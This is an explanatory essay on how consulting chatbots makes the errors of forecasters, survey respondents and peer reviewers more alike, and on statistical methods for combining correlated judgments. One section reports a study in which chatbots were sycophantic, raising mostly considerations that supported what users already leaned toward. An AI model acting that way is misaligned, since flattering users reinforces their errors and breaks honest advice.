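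The community's score allows a rough correction. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, of which two models typically shared about 0.125. If the community's score of 0.084 was entirely due to chance, subtracting it from both figures leaves about 0.04 shared out of 0.08, a correlation of about 0.5. The correction is loose, partly because the models may have learned some outcomes in training, but it suggests that using different chatbots restores only part of the lost independence. If the hundred panellists in the table were split evenly among three chatbots whose errors correlate at 0.5, the error of their average would fall from 7.6 points to 6.2. If the chatbots' errors were uncorrelated, it would fall to 4.4.

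Spiro then examined whether the models had already influenced people. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022, and compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after February 1, 2023. The community forecasts tended to move toward the forecasts the models later made (correlation 0.20). But the community was also moving toward the truth as news arrived, and the models' forecasts were informative about the truth. After allowing for this, he estimated the pull at 2.3% of the distance to the models' forecasts (95% interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

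This is weak evidence that no influence occurred. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the estimated size, and Spiro calculates that detecting it reliably would take around 500 questions. The later forecasts were made only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have formed a habit of consulting it, and the study used newer models than any available to forecasters then. The community forecast is also a median, so it would barely change if a minority of forecasters copied a chatbot.

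Spiro compared the average bias of people and models in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, their biases correlated at 0.87. On technology, for example, people and models both overestimated by about 25 points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. He concludes that the models had learned existing human biases from their training text, which is the harmful case in the calculation above.

Five areas are too few to establish this. The later figures rest on 60 questions, only six of them about health, and the change in correlation was not statistically significant. Luck also affects the results, because if few events in an area happen to occur, both people and models appear to have overestimated how likely they were.

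The models in these studies are old, and forecasting systems have improved a lot since. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between teams of ten professional forecasters and ten AI systems. A better model contributes less error to a panel, but it also gives people more reason to defer to it, so more of them share that error. Newer models don't necessarily offer more variety. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the strongest general-purpose models in a 2025 forecasting tournament made tightly correlated predictions, though Grok 4 differed from the rest. These correlations measure how similar the forecasts were, not how much error they shared.

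### Advice from one chatbot and from several

Chatbots tend to support whatever view the user expresses, so one might expect them to push people's views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 people and 30 tasks, such as dividing money, forecasting share prices and estimating taxes. Each participant did ten of the tasks. In each, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first discussed the task with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes.

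The chatbots were sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations they raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their choices differed by about one standard deviation, and the chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen. Instructing the chatbots to be more sycophantic almost eliminated the narrowing.

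The most likely reason for the convergence is that the chatbots supplied useful information. Participants became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. This kind of convergence can improve a panel, as when forecasters all read an accurate report. The experiment didn't measure whether participants' remaining errors became more correlated, and many of its tasks had no correct answer. Sycophancy may even limit the correlation, because chatbots give different arguments to people with different leanings, but it would do so by reinforcing the errors people started with.

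*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether people predict more accurately with advice from several AIs than from one. In the study, 348 people made 50 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. They recorded their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. In two of the three tasks, final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one (73.7% against 70.6% when predicting incomes). With five advisers, they were not significantly more accurate than with one in any task.

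Unanimous advice strongly influenced participants. When all three advisers disagreed with them about someone's income, they switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when only two did. When participants were right and all three advisers were wrong, they kept their answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when only two advisers were wrong. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the cases on which advisers agree differ from those on which they disagree. It still suggests a danger in asking several chatbots, since models that share mistakes will often be unanimous when they are wrong.

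### How often respondents and reviewers use chatbots

Estimates of how many survey respondents use chatbots vary widely with the population and the method. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants from one online platform reported using language models to help answer open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recorded copying and pasting in a survey about drones in mid-2025. Based on these records and respondents' admissions, the researchers suspected chatbot use among 8% of respondents to the standard survey on the platform Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

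Answers from suspected chatbot users were more alike than the rest, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 respondents. Some of this similarity may be due to the platform rather than the chatbots, because about 41 of the 46 came from Mechanical Turk. Many respondents there also had closely related internet addresses, so they may have been working together.

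Peer reviewers are more like the experts on an AI panel. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis that classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The average overlap between two reviews, as a share of the shorter list, rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027. A third reviewer added an average of 5.5 new problems for ICLR 2027, down from 6.1 for ICLR 2026.

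Among reviews of the same paper, two that a detector flagged as written or edited by a language model shared 4.5 percentage points more of their criticisms than two unflagged ones. Similar wording can't explain most of this difference, because having a model polish or rewrite older human reviews raised the measured overlap by less than one point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and the comparison doesn't show that chatbots caused either increase. Shared criticisms also aren't necessarily errors, since two reviewers may have found the same real flaw.

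A randomised trial gives better evidence about reviewers' scores. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) assigned some reviewers for the ICML 2026 conference to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of all reviewers under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy said they had used one. Papers under the two policies received average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

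The spread of scores offers a clue about whether reviewers' errors stayed independent, which equal averages can't show. If models had led reviewers of the same paper to make similar errors, those errors would have cancelled less, and papers' average scores would have varied more under the permissive policy. Instead, their standard deviation was slightly smaller under that policy, 0.72 compared with 0.74. But a tendency toward cautious scores could hide the effect, and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written with AI help gave middling scores more often.

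Chatbots may therefore make reviewers' criticisms more alike while leaving their verdicts fairly independent. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) supports this reading, concluding from earlier conferences that reviewers used models mainly to write and organise reviews. Forecasts from a panel on AI timelines might not stay as independent, because panelists can get the forecast itself from a chatbot as easily as the wording of their explanation.

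### What a survey of AI experts could do

Organisers should ask respondents whether they consulted a model, which one, and what estimate it gave, but they shouldn't rely on the answers alone. When Xu and Malkin asked respondents on Prolific whether they had used AI, every one said no, despite a promise that admitting it would not affect payment. Records of pasting can expose some AI use in written answers, but a respondent can also read an estimate, such as a year, in a chatbot window and type it in. Organisers could put the survey's questions to the main models on the day it opens and check whether respondents' numbers cluster around the models' answers. Clustering would suggest AI use but not prove it, since well-informed people may agree with a model independently.

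A ban on AI use is unlikely to solve the problem, as the ICML reviewers showed. More practically, organisers can record a first answer before any consultation, as in a Delphi survey, then let respondents use whatever they like and answer again. Respondents may have discussed the question with a chatbot weeks before their first answer, so organisers should also ask about past use.

Keeping the judgments separate can also improve decisions. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two procedures using ten existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. In the first, a person saw the AI's advice before deciding. In the second, a person and the AI judged separately, and another person who hadn't seen the AI's answer settled any disagreement. The second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall.

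People accepted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. The second person was worse at rejecting wrong AI answers, but the AI was right in 77% of cases. Part of the gain may come from adding another person's judgment. The procedure needed this extra judgment in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

To measure how consulting models affects independence, organisers have to compare people who use models with people who don't. Random assignment is better than asking for volunteers for each group, because the volunteers will differ in other ways. About half of the ICML reviewers said they would accept either policy, which suggests that enough experts might agree to be randomly assigned. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) offers a useful design. It randomly assigned forecasters to different AI assistants,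 one of them deliberately biased, and set out to compare the accuracy of each group's combined forecast as well as its members' individual forecasts.

Some people will ignore their assignment. If the rates of use in a survey matched those at ICML, use would differ between the groups by only 69 percentage points, and the difference in their average answers would understate the effect of consulting a model by about a third. Organisers could calculate how strongly errors correlate within each group on questions that resolve within months. On distant questions, such as when AGI will arrive, they could compare only the spread of the answers and their distance from the models' answers.

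## How to combine judgments whose errors are correlated

After collecting a panel's answers, the organiser can no longer make them independent but can still choose how much weight to give each one. Two answers that largely repeat each other should together get less weight than two separate ones. The improvement depends on how well the organiser knows the correlations, which they usually have to estimate from the panel's record on earlier questions.

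### Weights that allow for correlation

The covariance of two sources' errors is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. Put the covariances in a square table Σ, with each source's own error variance on the diagonal. If no source leans consistently one way, the weights that add up to 1 and give the smallest expected squared error are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1),

where 1 is a column of ones and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the table. The economists Bates and Granger proposed finding weights from error covariances in 1969, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts.

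Suppose three equally good sources, A, B and C, each have an error variance of 1. The errors of A and B correlate at 0.8, perhaps because both rely on the same report, and C's errors are unrelated to theirs. A plain average of the three has an error variance of (3 + 2 × 0.8)/9 = 0.51. One way to find the best weights by hand is to average A and B first, which gives a variance of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, and then combine that average with C, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. C gets a weight of 0.47 and A and B get 0.26 each, which lowers the error variance to 0.47. The typical error is only about 4% smaller than with equal weights, even though the errors of A and B are highly correlated.

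The formula can also produce negative weights. If one forecaster's typical error is 10 points, another's is 15, and their errors correlate at 0.8, the weaker forecaster gets a weight of −0.24 and the better one 1.24. The weaker forecaster's weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, here 0.67. The weaker forecaster makes much the same mistakes as the better one, but larger, so if the weaker one's estimate is higher, both are probably too high.

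### Why plain averages are hard to beat

These weights assume that the organiser knows the correlations. If the true correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.6, the weaker forecaster should get a weight of 0.07. An organiser who believed it was 0.8 would use −0.24 instead, and the combined forecast would have an error variance of 113, compared with 100 for the better forecaster alone. Correlation estimates based on ten past questions are commonly off by 0.2.

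The cost of estimating weights has a simple form if errors are normally distributed and have no constant lean. With n sources and N past questions, the estimated weights give an error variance that is on average

(N − 1)/(N − n)

times the lowest possible one. In the example with A, B and C, weights estimated from 25 questions give 0.52, slightly worse than the plain average's 0.51. The organiser needs at least 29 past questions before the estimated weights come out ahead. With 15 models and 30 questions, estimation nearly doubles the error variance.

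Simple averages have repeatedly outperformed more sophisticated weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, and estimation error explains much of it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that equal weights are exactly optimal when all sources have the same error variance and every pair has the same covariance. In that case, estimating weights can only reduce accuracy. The pattern of errors can also change over time, so weights that suited past questions may not suit new ones.

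An organiser who knows which sources overlap can get most of the benefit without estimating anything. Averaging A and B, then averaging the result with C, gives an error variance of 0.475, almost exactly the optimum. *Combining Forecasts* describes a forecaster who did this by judgment. The forecaster had used how often books reach first place on a bestseller list and how often they reach the top three, noticed that the first partly repeated the second, and gave the first less weight, which moved the forecast from 0.34 to 0.36. It is harder to tell which language models to group, because strong models from different companies make similar mistakes.

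Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who answer test questions accurately, but it doesn't adjust for correlation between their errors. Better weighting may not help much when a panel's errors are heavily correlated. For Kohli's nine judges, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges were independent.

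### When to push an average away from 50%

A plain average of probabilities can be too cautious even when every judge is well calibrated. Suppose an event had a 50% chance before anyone looked at the evidence, and three judges each put it at 70%. If the judges have separate evidence, each judge's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the combined odds are 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If all three read the same report, the combined probability should stay at 70%.

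Extremizing moves a combined probability further from 50%. A common version averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a factor d:

log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) = (d/n) × sum of log(p_i / (1 − p_i)),

where p_i is judge i's probability and p̂ is the combined one.

| Evidence behind three forecasts of 70% | Correct answer | d = 1 | d = √3 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge has separate evidence | 93% | 70% | 81% | 93% |
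| All have the same evidence | 70% | 70% | 81% | 93% |

The forecasts are the same in both rows, so the organiser has to know something about where they came from to tell which factor is right. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing and those from widely different sources need a lot. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs very little extremizing or none, because the members' forecasts have already converged and probably reflect most of the available information.

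The formula also assumes that the event had a base rate of 50%. If the base rate was instead 10%, and three judges with separate evidence each say 30%, then each has found evidence in the event's favour, and their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 86%. Extremizing with d = √3 lowers the forecast to 19%. A safer version measures each judge's log odds from the base rate rather than from even odds, but people disagree about the base rate on questions such as the chance of an AI catastrophe.

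A factor above 1 can also help because individual forecasts may be too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which language-model agents search the news and estimate probabilities. The paper reports that the models' estimates were skewed toward 50%. On one set of questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. Multiplying the log odds of that average by √3, a factor taken from earlier theoretical work, improved the score to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had given.

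Making a combined forecast more extreme helps only if the forecasts are usually on the right side of 50%. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, without search tools, about 94 prediction-market questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Averaging the log odds gave more extreme probabilities in this case and scored even worse.

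### The surprisingly popular answer

An organiser can learn something about shared evidence by asking each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is large and historic. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People who know these rates but are unsure of the truth will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. Only 60% actually do, so "no" is more common than predicted. The correct answer is therefore the "surprisingly popular" one, even though most people got the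 question wrong.

Asking people how confident they are doesn't achieve the same thing. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideally rational people would give the same votes with the same confidence, even though the correct answers differ. The predictions in the table follow from their figures.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia (South Carolina) |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
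| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

No formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, but the predictions separate them.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The art questions show how shared knowledge can bias a vote. People know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to call any given work expensive, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work in the right price category, while a majority of professionals placed such a work above $30,000 only 10% of the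 time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

The gain was only 14% on the general-knowledge questions, compared with 48% on state capitals. People's average predictions on the general-knowledge questions were mostly close to an even split, so they rarely justified overturning the majority. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the idea to language models and report that it beat majority voting on several datasets.

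Surveys on AI could use the method because it doesn't need an answer key. The LEAP panel already asks members to predict the panel's votes on how fast AI has progressed. If it also asked which scenario each member expects, the organisers could compare actual support for each scenario with predicted support. The comparison would be misleading if members misjudged their colleagues for reasons unrelated to the evidence, for example by assuming economists are more sceptical than they really are.

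### Pivoting numerical estimates

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, developed a version for numbers, called pivoting. Each person gives an estimate and guesses the average estimate of everyone else. If f is the average estimate and g the average guess about others, the simplest version is

f + (f − g) = 2f − g.

Suppose everyone has read a report that gives 2030 as the date of some event. Each person also has private evidence, which points to 2040 on average, and gives it the same weight as the report, so their estimates average 2035. Each person knows that the others have read the report but not what private evidence they have. Their best guess about that evidence is their own estimate, so on average they expect others to answer 2032.5, halfway between 2030 and 2035. The average estimate, f, is 2.5 years later than the average prediction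 of others' answers, g, which indicates that the private evidence points to a later date than the report. The pivot adds this gap to f, moving the average to 2037.5.

The correction is still too small here. The ideal correction divides the gap by pw, where p is the share of people who have private evidence and w is the weight they put on it. In the example, p is 1 and w is 0.5, which gives 2040, but an organiser rarely knows either number. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) therefore proposes doubling the correction, to 3f − 2g. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd that fits the model, this is the largest fixed correction whose expected squared error is never higher than that of the plain average.

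The doubled correction beat the plain average on all twelve datasets, which included guesses about calories, grocery prices and basketball results, and was the best of seven methods on eight of them. The improvement ranged from under 1% for one set of basketball games to about 30% for one set of coin-bias estimates. The proof assumes that people reason correctly about what others know, which they only partly do. In Palley and Soll's experiments, the simple pivot helped most when a coin's true chance of heads was near 50%, and less near 0 or 100%.

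If nobody has private evidence, everyone expects others to give the same answer, so f equals g and the pivot changes nothing, however wrong the report is.

### When a combination beats its best member

An average nearly always beats a typical member, but beating the best one is harder. Suppose the weaker of two forecasters has a typical error k times the better one's, and their errors correlate at ρ. Their plain average beats the better forecaster alone only if

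k² + 2ρk < 3.

A plain average of two forecasts beats the better forecaster alone only if the weaker forecaster's typical error isn't too much larger. It can be up to 73% larger if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 30% larger at a correlation of 0.5 and 11% at 0.8. Since strong language models' errors are highly correlated, averaging the best model with even a slightly weaker one can easily do worse than using the best model alone.

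*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best of the 101 allowed combinations used two forecasts from a model that the researchers had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but the best combination without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because similar models could replace them. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions on which they scored it, so a different combination might do best on new questions.

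In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker models could match a stronger one without using its forecasts. They sorted 70 models into 16 groups and tried 1,121 pairs of weaker models, learning the weights on half of the data and scoring the pairs on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the group's best model. Adding a third model raised this to 12 groups, and a fourth or fifth brought no further gain.

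This is less useful in practice than it sounds, because the researchers identified the successful pairs after seeing the scores. A pair chosen at random would have matched the best model 28% of the time with learned weights and 6% with a plain average. Some questions also had several related parts, and the random split could put one part in the training half and another in the test half, which may have made the learned weights look better than they were. On the other hand, the best model in each group was picked by its score on the test half, which made it harder to match than a model chosen in advance.

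Learned weights also did much better than a plain average in Douven's study, scoring 0.241 against 0.313. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy, and nine of the 15 models got negative weights. Douven takes this as evidence that the gain came from combining different errors. But 0.241 is barely better than always saying 50%, so much of the gain may have come from making bad forecasts less confident. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts, and could only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, scored 0.243.

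Running one system repeatedly is simpler, but extra runs soon help very little. Averaging ten runs of AIA Forecaster cut its Brier score by 0.0042. If the runs differ only by chance, averaging ten removes nine-tenths of the error that repetition can remove, so averaging an unlimited number would have given a score of about 0.1135. The remaining error is shared by every run or comes from the unpredictability of the events.

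A forecaster whose errors differ from the others' can add more to a combination than one with similar errors, even if it is less accurate. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A combination that gave AIA Forecaster about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. On another set of questions, AIA Forecaster scored 0.075, the market price 0.097, and the combination 0.079, so adding the market price did not improve on AIA Forecaster alone.

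### Choosing the best member in advance

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found almost no benefit from combining predictions. They had 20 language models, 346 managers and three investors predict how much money 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking. Combining the top three models, all 20 models, or all the models and people lowered the correlation. Pairing Gemini with the best human lowered it to 0.67. Only a pair of the strongest models did better than Gemini alone, at 0.77, and that improvement was not statistically significant.

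Two features of the tournament made it hard for a combination to win. All the judges read the same standard summaries, so they had no separate evidence to pool. And Csaszar and colleagues could identify the best model only after the projects had closed. Someone choosing beforehand would have needed to rely on the models' earlier results, which don't reliably predict later ones. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 new projects, the models' rankings in the two tests correlated at only 0.54. In Douven's study, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original set of questions but ninth on those that resolved after the models' training data ended.

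Relying on one judge can be more accurate than averaging, but only if the organiser is likely enough to pick the best one. Suppose three judges have typical errors of 8, 12 and 12 points, and each pair's errors correlate at 0.5. Their average has a typical error of 8.7, so the best judge alone would be more accurate, but an organiser who picks the wrong one gets a typical error of 12. Picking one judge beats averaging on expected squared error only if the organiser has at least an 84% chance of picking the right one. An organiser with a moderately informative record can compromise by averaging the few judges who have done best so far, which excludes the weakest without relying on a single judge.

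### Giving judges different evidence

Organisers can do more about correlated errors before the judges answer than any formula can afterwards. Suppose 20 documents each give an estimate of some quantity, with unrelated errors that are typically 10 points. If five judges all read the same four documents and average the estimates, each judge is off by about 5 points, and so is the panel's average. If each judge reads a different four, each is still off by about 5 points, but the panel's average is off by only about 2.2 because it draws on all 20 documents.

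Splitting the evidence among judges works only if the documents come from separate sources. Five news stories based on one press release are a single source. Splitting can also backfire when a question depends on combining several facts, because each judge may have too few of them to find the answer. In that case the judges need to exchange their evidence after recording their first answers.

New evidence also helped AIA Forecaster settle disagreements between runs. The plain average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, where lower is better. A supervising model that read the forecasts and their reasons, then made its own forecast, did worse at 0.1168. It scored 0.1125 when it searched for facts that would settle the disagreements and replaced the average only if it was highly confident.

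### The bias that weights cannot reach

If every judge's answer is too high by the same amount b, then any weighted average is also too high by b, because the weights add to 1, even if some are negative. Pivoting and choosing the surprisingly popular answer can move the result away from a misleading report, but only if some judges have better evidence of their own. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

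An organiser can use known outcomes to measure a panel's constant bias and correct for it. If the panel has overestimated the probability of events by 10 points on average over hundreds of similar questions, the organiser can subtract 10 points from its next forecast. This works only if the bias stays the same. Nobody has a set of resolved questions about when AGI will arrive, so the bias in a panel's AGI dates can't be measured this way.
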